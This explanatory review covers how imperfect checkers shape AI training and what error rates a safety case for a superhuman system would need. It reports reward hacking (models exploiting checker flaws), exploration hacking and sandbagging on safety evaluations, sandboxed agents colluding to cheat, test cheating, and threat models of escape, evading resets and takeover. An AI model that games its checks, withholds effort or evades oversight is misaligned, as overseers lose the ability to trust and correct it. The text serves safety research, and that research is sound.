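The equation uses one false-approval rate for all bad outputs. A systematic error breaks this assumption, because some bad outputs are much more likely to be approved than others and the system can learn to produce them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds of error directly. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can always compute the right answer, and added one specific flaw at a time to an otherwise perfect checker. The table shows the percentage of new sums that two small open models answered correctly.

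| Flaw in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Approves half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Refuses half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Refuses right answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Approves answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Approves anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
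| Approves anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, though when the checker rejected half of OLMo's correct answers, the model was still well behind after 500 steps. Systematic false rejections were also fairly harmless, because the models learned to avoid whatever the checker rejected. In an extreme case, when the checker rejected every answer written in English, the Qwen model learned to do its arithmetic in Chinese.

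Systematic false approvals were far more damaging. When the checker approved any answer containing "Certainly", the Qwen model began its answers with that word and mostly kept doing real arithmetic. The checker soon approved its answers whether they were right or wrong, so training stopped teaching it anything. When the checker approved any answer containing "python", the model began writing what looked like computer code, followed by a result it had invented without running the code. It ended up far worse than before training, even though the checker never rejected a correct answer.

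*J* does not predict this collapse. A checker that never rejects a correct answer has a *b* of 0, so its *J* is 1 − *a*, which cannot fall below zero. Rad and colleagues' equation therefore implies that training might stall but should never make the model worse. The equation allows the error rates to change over time, but that alone does not correct the prediction, because the checker approves every wrong answer containing "python" and no other wrong answers.

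To find out what separates a plateau from a collapse, Egashira and colleagues trained more models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger for false approval. The outcome depended most on how often the model already used the phrase before training and on whether answers containing it were better or worse than the model's average, which they call conditional advantage. Common phrases led to collapse if they tended to appear in bad answers and to a plateau if they tended to appear in good ones. Rare phrases that tended to appear in bad answers usually disappeared before the model could exploit them.

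The same flaw can therefore be disastrous for one system and harmless for another. When Egashira and colleagues used the "python" checker on a Qwen model that had already learned to follow instructions, the model never wrote the word and learned almost as well as it would have with a perfect checker. The checker's reliability thus has to be measured for the particular system it will be used to train.

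Lowering a checker's error rate can even make the resulting models less accurate. Egashira and colleagues compared a checker that approved answers slightly too high or slightly too low with one that approved near misses on only one side. The second checker made strictly fewer mistakes, but the models trained with it were less accurate, apparently because training pushed them to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

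Making the flaw unreliable helped. When the checker approved "python" answers only 80% of the time, the models learned slowly but did not collapse completely, and at 50% they stopped exploiting the flaw. Using a perfect checker on one step in ten fixed most of the damage in the plateau cases, but preventing collapse required using one on every second step.

### Why the training record cannot expose false approvals

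A developer watching the "python" run without knowing the right answers would have seen the approval rate climb toward 100%. Moya and colleagues prove that studying the record more closely would not have shown whether any approved answers were wrong. The checker gives the same verdicts in a case where every approved answer is correct and a case where some are wrong, so the prompts, answers, rewards and changes to the model are the same too. Any alarm based only on these records will go off equally often in both cases.

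The proof assumes that the developer knows nothing about correctness apart from the checker's verdicts. Developers usually know a little more, for instance that a blank page cannot be a correct proof. This knowledge comes from outside the training record, and Moya and colleagues conclude that some such information is necessary. They propose audits, in which a trustworthy judge examines some of the approved answers and the developer trains the model to avoid the mistakes found. In the digit task, auditing a random quarter of the approved answers raised correctness from 2.2% to 95.2%, and auditing all of them raised it to 97.2%.

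These audits took little effort and were never wrong, because a program could compute the correct digits. Audits of work that nobody can judge confidently would contain errors, and Moya and colleagues leave that case to future research.

The mathematics also shows how a small problem can grow. Wrong answers that win approval contribute to each training update in proportion to their share of all approved answers, so training pushes harder toward them as they become more common. In one set of simplified simulations, correctness rose throughout training when wrong answers initially made up 10% of approved answers. When they initially made up 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the start.

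### Structure, rate and the contrary cases

The same pattern runs through most of the 58 studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed. They conclude that the structure of a checker's errors determines the kind of outcome training has, and the error rate determines how severe it is. Random errors mostly slow learning. False approvals that a model can trigger at will lead to plateaus or collapse, sometimes even when they are very rare at first. Systematic errors that the model cannot exploit gradually reduce accuracy or do limited harm.

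Natural errors can belong to the last group. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines false approvals that already existed in a widely used set of programming tests, whereas most earlier experiments added errors on purpose. According to Gupta and Joshi, these leaky tests raised the model's training score by about eight points but left its accuracy on separate problems almost unchanged. The wrong programs that slipped through did not become more common over 800 steps. A checker can have a systematic flaw for a long time before any model learns to use it, if one ever does.

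Some models collapse under purely random errors. *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested models on mathematics with the rewards reversed for a random share of the questions. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.02% with rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.85% with none reversed. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where *J* is 0.4 and Rad and colleagues' theory predicts only slower learning. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), which develops a way to correct training for known error rates, found that random reversals lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points, depending on the model and task. Part of that loss may come from its training setup, which left out a standard limit on how far each update can move the model. Restoring the limit recovered about six points.

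Errors that resemble the model's own mistakes are worse than random ones. Zhu and Kang replaced the answer key with wrong answers the model itself had produced. According to a blog post on their work by the investment firm Bridgewater (2026), earlier research had claimed that training on entirely wrong answers reduced performance by only about 5%. Zhu and Kang found that many of the supposedly wrong answers in that research were right. With answers that were actually wrong, test accuracy fell by more than 9%.

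Some models also improve when, according to the theory, they shouldn't. When researchers rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random, which gives a *J* of 0, its score on a standard mathematics test rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) notes that Llama and OLMo models don't show such gains, and argues that the Qwen models had already seen the test questions. Other researchers attribute the gains to a side effect of the training algorithm, and the dispute is still open. Either way, some of the apparent tolerance for bad supervision may come from what a model knew beforehand, and Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a Qwen model.

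In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) looked for a better predictor than the overall error rate. Their models had to name the factors that led a set of access rules to allow or block an action. There were only 124,416 possible situations, so a program could compute exactly which factors mattered and give each answer a true score. Training with this score raised the average from 0.731 to 0.871.

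They then trained models with flawed versions of the score. One version checked only whether the factors a model named were enough to settle the decision, and did not penalize irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case naming eight factors where three decided the matter. The flawed score finished at 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. Another version came from a checker that used an outdated rulebook with one rule missing. Its scores were much too low, but models trained on them did about as well as those trained on the exact score. The checker still ranked better explanations above worse ones almost every time, and the training algorithm depends mainly on this ranking.

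Arunkumar and colleagues measure how often a checker prefers the worse of two outputs, and whether it tends to score too high or too low. In their experiments, overgenerous checkers did more harm than severe ones for the same amount of misranking. Overgenerous checkers were also worse when they repeated the work with different software and another model, but the damage was smaller. Padding lowered the score by 0.218 points in the original experiment and by between 0.017 and 0.096 in the ten repeats, and they could not explain the difference. Random errors also did harm. Misreading each factor 15% of the time corrupted about 80% of the explanations and left the model below its starting score.

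All of these results come from present-day models, most of them small, on tasks whose answers researchers can look up or compute. The models in Arunkumar's experiments had about four billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and Gupta and Joshi found few studies that trained one with more than 32 billion. Egashira and colleagues repeated their main experiment at that size and saw the same delays, plateaus and collapses. Nobody has run such an experiment on a system whose work is beyond its supervisors, because the experiment requires knowing the right answers. The results are good evidence about how training responds to different kinds of error, but they don't show what error rate would be safe for a superhuman system.

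### Errors that shift as the system improves

A supervisor's error rates can change even if the supervisor doesn't. The clearest measurement in Gupta and Joshi's survey comes from Yefan Zhou and colleagues, who asked AI judges to assess answers without an answer key. As the models writing the answers became stronger, the share of wrong answers that a judge correctly refused fell from 68% to 17%, so its false-approval rate rose from 32% to 83%. This is presumably because a stronger model's mistakes are more plausible. Even if the judge never refused a right answer, its *J* could be at most 0.17, down from 0.68.

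A developer could easily miss this. Suppose the weaker model is right half the time and the stronger one 90% of the time, and the judge approves every right answer. If 76% of the weaker model's approved answers are right and 92% of the stronger model's are, almost all of the improvement comes from the model. The judge raises the share of right answers by 26 percentage points with the weaker model, but by less than two with the stronger one.

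In the same work, false rejections were concentrated on hard problems. Judges rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% to the easiest. An average over problems of mixed difficulty would hide how badly the judges did on the hard ones.

Zhou and colleagues compared different models rather than following one model through training, but there is some evidence from training itself. In Egashira's experiments, the checker that accepted near misses was approving almost every wrong answer by about step 50. In another study in the survey, a model was rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. The accuracy of those rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising. For checkers that have a correct answer key, Gupta and Joshi regard a general decline as a hypothesis that still needs direct testing.

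A better judge can slow the decline. When a weak AI judge scored medical answers against a list of criteria, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong judge, there was no such trend. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the system's own outputs at the start and end of training.

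## Why some errors are affordable when stakes are low

An AI system that handles refunds for an online shop will sometimes approve one it should have refused. If no refund can exceed $100 and the shop regularly retrains the system on its past decisions, these mistakes cost money but can't ruin the business. The shop can tolerate them because it has time to find them and correct the system.

Paul Christiano's *Low Stakes Alignment* (2021) defines the low-stakes setting as a precise research problem. In this setting, no single decision or small group of decisions matters much, so people need to care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. Good average behaviour is not enough in a high-stakes setting, where one or a few decisions can do serious damage.

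Christiano counts a setting as low-stakes only if, besides a cap on each decision, AI systems cannot quickly corrupt the training process or seize control of resources. If they try, people must be able to keep retraining them until their behaviour changes, before anything irreversible happens. A refund system that could rewrite its own training data would therefore not be low-stakes, even with the $100 limit.

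Some researchers think AI development as a whole has been similarly forgiving. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who used to work on AI safety at Redwood Research, argues in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that alignment is easier than expected because developers can fail many times and learn from their failures. He thinks progress is too smooth for any new model to gain a decisive advantage. But Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, told Transformer that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are very superhuman.

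### Why losses grow more slowly than the number of decisions

Christiano describes the stakes with three quantities: the largest loss that one decision can cause (ρ), the delay before retraining, counted in decisions (*k*), and the total number of decisions (*T*). He measures the loss from a decision as if the system will behave perfectly from the next decision onward, so ρ includes the lasting consequences of a bad decision but not the losses from later mistakes.

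This definition lets us add up the losses one decision at a time. If a perfectly aligned system is going to take over from the real one, delaying the takeover by one decision adds a loss equal to the difference in value between the real system's choice and the aligned system's, which is at most ρ. Delaying it by *T* decisions covers the whole period, so a system that never learned could lose as much as ρ*T*.

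Retraining can make the total loss much smaller. If the training objective scores every decision correctly, retraining corrects mistakes and makes them rarer, and the total loss is at most a constant times ρ*k*√*T*.

The square root comes from a trade-off in the size of the corrections, η. Small corrections take a long time to remove the system's original bad behavior, which adds a loss proportional to 1/η. Large corrections let individual cases change the system too much, which adds a loss proportional to η*T*. The total loss is smallest when η is proportional to 1/√*T*, and both losses then grow in proportion to √*T*. The delay matters because the system can repeat a mistake up to *k* times before a correction takes effect, which can cause ρ*k* damage.

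The same reasoning applies when circumstances change. If the shop starts selling furniture, the system may judge furniture refunds badly at first, but it will adapt as the shop retrains it on the new cases. The shop doesn't have to anticipate every new kind of refund, because no single refund can cost much.

Mathematicians can prove this bound only for convex problems, in which small downhill steps always lead toward the best solution, and training a neural network is not convex. Christiano still expects a similar bound to hold, because difficulties in training would also limit any aligned system that developers could realistically have built instead. The experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with that expectation. He also accepts that nobody can compute the true value of every decision, since some consequences take years to appear.

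### What an imperfect supervisor adds

If a supervisor consistently approves certain bad decisions, retraining won't remove them, because training rewards them. Buhl and colleagues, whose plan for a slightly superhuman research system builds on Christiano's setting, add a second term for these errors:

total loss of order ρ*k*√*T* + ρε′*T*

Here ε′ is the share of decisions that may still be wrong after successful training. Suppose the refund system has a ρ of $100, a *k* of 10 and an ε′ of 1%, and ignore the constant factor.

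| Decisions | Loss while learning | Loss from approved errors | Total per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 | $11.00 |
| 1 million | $1 million | $1 million | $2.00 |
| 100 million | $10 million | $100 million | $1.10 |

The learning loss per decision shrinks toward zero, but the approved errors still cost up to $1 per decision. The shop might accept that cost as a normal expense. Retraining more often would reduce only the learning loss. A lower cap on refunds would reduce both losses, so limiting what one decision can do is useful even when nobody knows how to improve the supervisor.

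Low stakes still don't guarantee safety. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. If people cannot understand the steps, the situation can still get steadily worse. The second term in the formula describes this loss, which grows for as long as the system runs.

### A safety case for an AI researcher

A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system can be used safely under particular conditions. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for the copy of their research system that works in an offline data centre between resets. They want to show that the agent won't sabotage AI research, for example by faking results. A developer would have to defend four claims:

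1. Training has taught the agent to play a debate game nearly as well as possible. In this game, AI systems argue over an answer, and the training reward depends on a judge's verdict.
2. An agent that plays the game this well makes mistakes in at most a share ε′ of cases.
3. While the developer is using the agent, its error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. An error rate of ε is too low to cause an unacceptable outcome.

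The second claim depends on the game's human judges. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training, so they worry only about systematic ones. They suggest testing human judges in fields with known answers, such as mathematics, but accept that the results may not carry over to other fields. They also list determining what level of systematic error is "low enough" as an unsolved problem. The sketch therefore shows where a limit on the supervisor's errors would fit into the argument, but doesn't give a value for it.

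The developer continues training the agent during use to keep its error rate down. Debates evaluate every answer and action, on questions such as whether an action is the right next step, and the developer retrains the agent every *k* steps. An agent that behaved well only during its original training would therefore face the same training pressure in use.

The fourth claim depends on the data centre being isolated. The agent can harm the outside world only by escaping or through what it sends out, which could be a false paper or malicious code. Buhl and colleagues analyse only the case of the false paper. They leave two other issues to separate arguments: the copy of the system that talks to developers, and the risk that the two copies secretly cooperate.

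Before anyone uses a paper, a version of the model trained as a checker debates it *n* times, and the developer accepts it only if it passes every time. Suppose each check approves 30% of bad papers and refuses 5% of good ones, and the checks err independently. Ten checks would let through about six in every million bad papers, but would refuse 40% of the good ones. However, if a paper contains a flaw that the checker never recognises, it will pass all ten.

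### Thirty bad actions in a thousand

Buhl and colleagues use *Z* for the smallest number of bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome. For example, checks on the final paper might catch one faked measurement but miss a few dozen that support one another. The researchers cannot tell which errors the judges will miss or how harmful those will be, so they assume the worst and treat each error as if a highly competent saboteur had chosen it.

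They give no figures, so suppose that the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, that ε is 1% and that *Z* is 30. About ten bad actions are expected. If each action goes wrong independently of the others, the chance of at least 30 bad ones is

P(*X* ≥ 30) = Σ C(1000, *i*) × 0.01<sup>*i*</sup> × 0.99<sup>1000 − *i*</sup>, summed from *i* = 30 to 1,000

This comes to about two in ten million. Even over a thousand separate runs, the chance that any run reaches 30 is about one in 5,000. A higher error rate changes the result greatly.

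| ε | Expected bad actions | Chance of 30 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | About 2 in 10 million |
| 2% | 20 | About 1 in 50 |
| 3% | 30 | Slightly more than half |

Doubling ε from 1% to 2% makes disaster about 100,000 times as likely. The agent doesn't need to be nearly perfect, but its expected number of errors has to stay well below *Z*.

Buhl and colleagues note that continued training might also lower *Z* by making the agent more capable, so that it could do the same harm with fewer actions. If *Z* fell from 30 to 15 while ε stayed at 1%, the chance of disaster would rise to about one in twelve. They also leave open what should count as an action in the data centre. A developer would have to decide this before estimating *Z* or ε, because a single experiment might be one action or several hundred.

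### Errors that arrive together

The calculation assumes that one error does not make another more likely. Suppose instead that four runs in five contain no errors, while one in five involves a topic the agent misunderstands and has an error rate of 5%. The average error rate is still 1%, but nearly every one of those runs will contain at least 30 bad actions, so about one run in five would lead to disaster.

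Buhl and colleagues suggest using a probability distribution for ε instead of a single number, which would account for such variation if the developer knew how ε varied. Their worst-case assumption sets *Z* at the smallest number of bad actions that would be enough, so it already allows for errors that work together perfectly, but it doesn't allow for errors that cluster in time. An agent that behaved perfectly in 99 runs and badly throughout the hundredth would also have an average error rate of 1%.

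Frequent retraining offers some protection against this, but only if the debates expose the bad actions. If they do and *k* is well below 30, the developer can start correcting the agent before it reaches *Z*.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that AI agents doing research are likely to make more correlated mistakes than human researchers, because the agents share weights, training data and training methods. They give the example of ten papers that each offer evidence that a new model is safe. Together the papers look convincing, but if all ten rely on the same mistaken theory of how models behave, they are much weaker evidence than ten independent results.

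### Runs that are not separate

If bad actions in one run could build on those in another, the agent would need only about three runs to accumulate 30. Buhl and colleagues say their argument works only if the runs are isolated, so they reset the data centre, but they recognise that the agent might interfere with the reset. Copies of the same model might also coordinate without communicating, because each could work out what the others were likely to do. Buhl and colleagues suggest regular external checks that the developer is following the procedure, and measures to prevent suspicious correlations between outputs over long periods.

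The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed that agents meant to be isolated may still be able to work together. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents were running in separate sandboxes (restricted computing environments) when they began helping one another cheat. They were not working in an offline data centre that was reset after each task, so the case is better evidence of how easily isolation can fail than of how well such a data centre would work.

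Separate runs could also serve the same hidden aim without any wrong answers. Many research questions have several good answers, and an agent could always choose the one that suits its aim. In *Unexploitable search*, a follow-up to the safety case, researchers at the AI Security Institute give the example of advice on which experiments to run. Each piece of advice might be sound, while the agent consistently avoids mentioning problems the developers have overlooked. This would not affect ε, which counts only wrong answers.

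As a remedy, they propose a game that rewards the agent for varying its answers. An opponent secretly chooses a category of answers before the agent responds. If the agent's answer falls into that category, the opponent wins by producing a similarly good answer outside it. The agent does best by spreading its choices across all good answers, which makes it hard to pursue one hidden aim over many questions. The researchers assume that every harmful answer has a harmless near-copy that scores about as well. Under that assumption, and with unlimited computing power, at least half of the agent's answers would be harmless.

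One critic objected that half is far too low and that he saw no way to get from there to almost none. He preferred to penalise the agent for departing from what a person would have done. One of the researchers replied that this would require sufficiently capable people, which developers can't count on having once the agent surpasses human ability. He also argued that in low-stakes settings it may be enough to stop harmful answers from serving a common purpose. The researchers had not yet tested the game and did not know how well it would work with realistic computing power.

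### An agent that withholds effort

The first claim in the safety case, that training has taught the agent to play well, fails if the agent can influence what it learns. Reinforcement learning strengthens an agent's successful attempts, so the agent can avoid learning a behaviour by never trying it. Researchers call this exploration hacking. In a debate, an agent might conceal a good counterargument by never using it. Its scores would level off, and the developer might conclude that training was complete.

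Buhl and colleagues want "exploration guarantees", meaning evidence that the agent isn't passing up large rewards. They don't know how to get them and call this a major gap. One of their ideas is to freeze one debater and train its opponent further. If the frozen debater's score barely falls, it probably wasn't underperforming. They consider this problem easier than detecting hidden motives, because a developer can define missed reward precisely. But the definition is useful only if the rewards are mostly right. If the judge is bad, an agent that explores more may find more ways to fool it.

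Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, show that a model can resist training in this way. They taught a small model to write faulty code whenever a task appeared to come from a safety evaluation. It passed about 65% of the tests normally and about 20% on tasks that looked like safety evaluations. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct code. Models that had learned the habit thoroughly barely improved on the tasks that looked like evaluations, while those that had learned it weakly improved substantially.

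The countermeasures worked fairly well. An AI monitor given only the model's final answers could reliably distinguish the model from weaker ones performing at full ability. About 100 steps of training on good examples from an even smaller model restored the original model's performance. However, this training required a way to tell which examples were good, and the researchers expected a stealthier model to be harder to detect than their own models.

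They also found that leading models sometimes reason about holding back when they know enough about their training, although a model that reasons about this may not succeed at it. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that current models don't appear to sabotage research on their own, but that some have shown signs of secretly underperforming. For now, the possibility of withheld effort is mainly a reason to doubt that a flat training curve shows the limit of a model's ability.

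### An error rate that nobody can measure

If a developer could check the agent's actions, estimating ε would be straightforward. If about 300 randomly chosen actions contained no errors, the developer could be 95% confident that ε was below 1%, provided the sample was representative. Developers can do something similar for parts of AI research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents built with Claude Opus 4.8 each tried to correct one known fault in a model, such as deception, and existing tests determined whether the correction worked.

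Other research questions have no such test. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about a much more capable model. Checking 300 such judgements would measure how often the reviewers agreed with the agent. An error rate from easier tasks is a poor substitute, because bad behaviour can become more common as tasks get harder. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time when given impossible coding tasks.

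Buhl and colleagues designed their argument with this problem in mind. They compare the debate with an ideal process instead of checking outputs directly. The ideal process would examine every argument and counterargument and ask for a human judgement at the end of each line of argument. Running it would require far too many resources, but a proof that debate gives nearly the same answers would put a limit on the error rate. The developer would still have to show that the ideal process usually reaches the truth, so the argument again depends on the quality of human judgement.

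Wei Dai, a researcher who commented on the online version of the sketch, objected that debates might raise questions unlike any the judges had considered. People deal with such questions through slow philosophical reasoning and can go wrong without noticing. A member of the institute's team broadly agreed but hoped that debate could at least identify when a question was too unfamiliar. He pointed out that physicists saw the limits of Newton's theory before they had a better one. The system would then decline to answer some questions it could have answered correctly. That is tolerable if people can manage without those answers, but a serious handicap if they are competing with others who use them.

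Bowkis and colleagues suggest two ways to recover some ground truth. Non-experts could supervise work that experts can check, or agents could work on finished research projects whose results came out after the agents' training data ended. Both would show how well a supervision method works across a limited capability gap, but neither provides answers to questions that no person has solved.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument "is not strong with current techniques", and they add in the online version that they aren't confident anyone can fill the gaps. They still think the sketch is useful because it identifies which evidence is missing, and because early systems used under careful conditions might do important safety research while the stakes are low.

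### From low stakes to high stakes

The agent's work can itself raise the stakes. For example, the agent might conclude in a paper that the next AI system is safe to release. Bowkis and colleagues warn that an overly optimistic assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone discovers the mistake. The data centre may have limited everything the agent could do directly, but the harm comes from a decision people make after reading the paper.

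In a high-stakes setting, a few bad actions can cause disaster, so the claim that an error rate of ε is harmless fails by definition. The claim that the error rate will stay below ε is also no longer justified, because retraining after a mistake isn't enough. The developer must know in advance that the agent will behave well in new situations and isn't merely pretending to be aligned during training. The other two claims, about how well the agent plays the debate game and what good play implies, can still hold. Buhl and colleagues think the low-stakes assumption probably won't hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems.

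One suggested extension of the argument is to apply something like the continued training to actions the agent is considering, before it carries any of them out. The agent would propose many candidates, which could reduce the expected loss further. This might be enough to control the error rate during use, but it would only partly address the harm from the errors that remain. It also depends on the judge recognising the dangerous candidates. If the judge has a blind spot, a larger set of candidates is more likely to include one that exploits it.

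The other suggestion is to make further use of the evidence for the first two claims. A method for finding situations in which the agent would behave differently could help rule out withheld effort and also generate realistic tests of how the agent would act in use. Buhl and colleagues add that a proven limit on the error rate would, in practice, be good evidence that the agent shares its developers' aims more generally. They think it plausible that people make fewer mistakes about severe harms, which would leave mostly trivial errors. That may be true of harms that are easy to see, but Bowkis and colleagues expect training to concentrate an agent's errors where reviewers are least likely to catch them. Buhl and colleagues say they are far from confident in either suggestion.

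## Why superintelligence may need a far more reliable supervisor

Several researchers expect almost any use of a superintelligence to be high-stakes. They conclude that it needs a far more reliable supervisor than a bounded superhuman system does. Their argument has four premises:

1. Some single actions open to a superintelligence would cause irreversible disaster.
2. The harder a system optimises for approval, the more its outputs concentrate where the supervisor errs.
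3. As the capability gap grows, the supervisor's errors become mostly systematic, so averaging over many judgements stops helping.
4. Nobody can safely discover such errors by letting the system act on them.

Much of this argument comes from *AGI Ruin*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky thinks people could solve the alignment problem with a hundred years and unlimited retries, and that most of the danger comes from having to succeed on the "first critical try".

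### When one bad action is enough

When the research agent took 1,000 actions with an ε of 1% and disaster required 30 bad ones, the risk was about two in ten million. If a single bad action is enough, a run is safe only when all 1,000 actions are good:

P(disaster) = 1 − (1 − ε)<sup>1000</sup> = 1 − 0.99<sup>1000</sup> ≈ 99.996%

| ε | Expected bad actions | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
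| 1% | 10 | 99.996% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 0.001% | 0.01 | 1% |
| 0.0001% | 0.001 | 0.1% |

To keep the risk to one in a thousand, the developer needs an ε of about one in a million. When disaster took 30 bad actions, an ε of about 1.6% would have been enough. The requirement is now about 16,000 times stricter, even though the number of actions and the accepted risk are the same.

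For *N* actions and an accepted risk of δ, the general rule is

ε ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)<sup>1/*N*</sup> ≈ δ/*N*

where the approximation holds for small δ. Ten times as many actions require an error rate ten times lower. If copies of a system take a billion actions between them, the limit falls to one in a trillion.

The formula treats errors as independent, but an ε of 1% would be too high even if they weren't. The chance of at least one bad action is always between ε and the expected number of bad actions, *N*ε. The required error rate is therefore between δ/*N* and δ, which here means between one in a million and one in a thousand. Clustering, which was so dangerous when disaster took 30 errors, now lowers the risk. An agent that behaves perfectly in 99 runs and badly throughout the hundredth causes disaster in 1% of runs, whereas independent errors at the same rate would cause it in nearly all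 of them.

These limits apply to the system's errors. If a supervisor approves each action before it happens, some of the required reliability can come from the supervisor instead. Suppose 1% of the 1,000 proposed actions are bad. The supervisor must then approve no more than one in 10,000 bad actions, assuming the system doesn't select the bad actions most likely to be approved.

The value of ε also depends on the accepted risk, δ, and Yudkowsky's is surprisingly high. He would accept a powerful AI that carried out some vital task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. With δ at 50%, ε could be about one in 1,400, which is still 14 times stricter than 1%. He is pessimistic because he expects present methods to fail almost every time, for reasons that recur, not because he demands a tiny risk.

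### How other industries compare

*Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (Barak, 2025) puts the rate of fatal accidents in modern commercial aviation at about one in 16 million flights. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, wants AI systems in high-stakes uses to comply with their specifications to any number of "nines" (a 99.999% success rate has five), with spending on safety that rises with the reliability required. He says nobody knows how to do this yet.

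Regulators also set limits on how likely a serious failure may be. US guidance for airliners allows a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour for a failure that would destroy the aircraft. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for serious damage to a reactor core is one in 10,000 per reactor per year. That is about one in 90 million per hour, roughly ten times looser than the aviation limit, and a containment building still surrounds a damaged core.

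An AI agent that took 1,000 actions an hour with an ε of one in a million would cause a disaster about once every thousand hours if each bad action were fatal. That rate is a million times the aviation limit. The comparison also understates the risk from AI, because an AI disaster could be far worse than an air crash, which kills hundreds of people and leaves an industry that can learn from it.

Barak notes that airlines took 50 years to cut deaths per kilometre travelled by a factor of about 100. He expects much less time to be available for AI, and points out that AI has no single measure of success like landing safely.

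Demonstrating such a low error rate would also be hard. About 300 flawless actions were enough to show an ε of 1%, but showing an ε of one in a million would take about three million. Those actions would all have to be representative of real use and checked by a judge who almost never misses a mistake.

### Stakes depend on the setting

Whether a supervisor's mistake is fatal depends on more than the AI's intelligence. Barak thinks the harm a hostile agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. His example is North Korea. With its present arsenal, it could have ruled much of the world 200 years ago, but today it is a poor and isolated state. Many aligned superintelligences might similarly contain a misaligned one. Barak also argues that very large attacks are disproportionately hard, so a more intelligent attacker wouldn't necessarily be able to wipe out humanity.

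A developer can also limit the harm a system could do by restricting what it can access. If only ten of an agent's 1,000 actions could do irreversible damage, an error rate of one in 10,000 on those ten would keep the risk of such damage to one in 1,000.

Yudkowsky has two replies. First, a sufficiently capable system could use almost any channel to the outside world to gain more power than its developer granted. Second, a system too restricted to do harm is also too weak to stop another developer from building an unrestricted one a year or two later. The second reply would be much weaker if governments could enforce the same restrictions on everyone. He doubts that they could do more than delay the problem unless they halted progress in hardware and software worldwide.

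Commenters on Barak's essay questioned relying on aligned AI systems for defence. One suggested that superintelligence might compress a century of technological progress into five years, and that aligned systems would have to find a defence against every lethal invention in time. People in 1825, for example, could not have stopped an asteroid, even though stopping one is possible in principle. Another commenter pointed out that the most powerful AI systems could be copies of one another, all misaligned for the same reason.

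Barak answered that he wasn't promising a good outcome, only that aligned systems could contain misaligned ones that they completely outmatched. This is a good reason to doubt that one faulty superintelligence must be fatal. But most of the other systems would have to be aligned, and their developers would have supervised them with much the same methods. If those methods shared a flaw, the systems meant to contain a misaligned one would be misaligned too.

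### How optimisation finds the supervisor's mistakes

Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a trick that earns the highest possible score from the supervisor. A model that writes a single answer submits one with the trick 0.1% of the time. If it writes 100 answers and submits the one with the highest score, that rises to 9.5%. With 1,000 answers it rises to 63%, and with 10,000 to nearly 100%. At that point the supervisor has misjudged nearly all the answers that reach the user, even though it judges ordinary answers as well as it did before.

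Researchers call this method best-of-*n* sampling, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what it does to real quality. A reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, optimised GPT-3 models against the smaller ones, and used the large one to see whether the answers had really improved. Quality rose at first and then fell. For best-of-*n* sampling, the gain closely followed

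*R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

where *d* is the square root of the drift from the original model, α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly the reward model's flaws eat into it. The gain peaks at *d* = α/2β and is gone at *d* = α/β. Gao and colleagues fitted this curve to data with up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000. Bigger reward models had a lower β, so their flaws took longer to show.

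Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to systematic errors the reward model makes on answers unlike its training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Random error alone doesn't explain the fall. If the score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve, selecting for a higher score always improves quality on average, even though part of the increase in score is noise.

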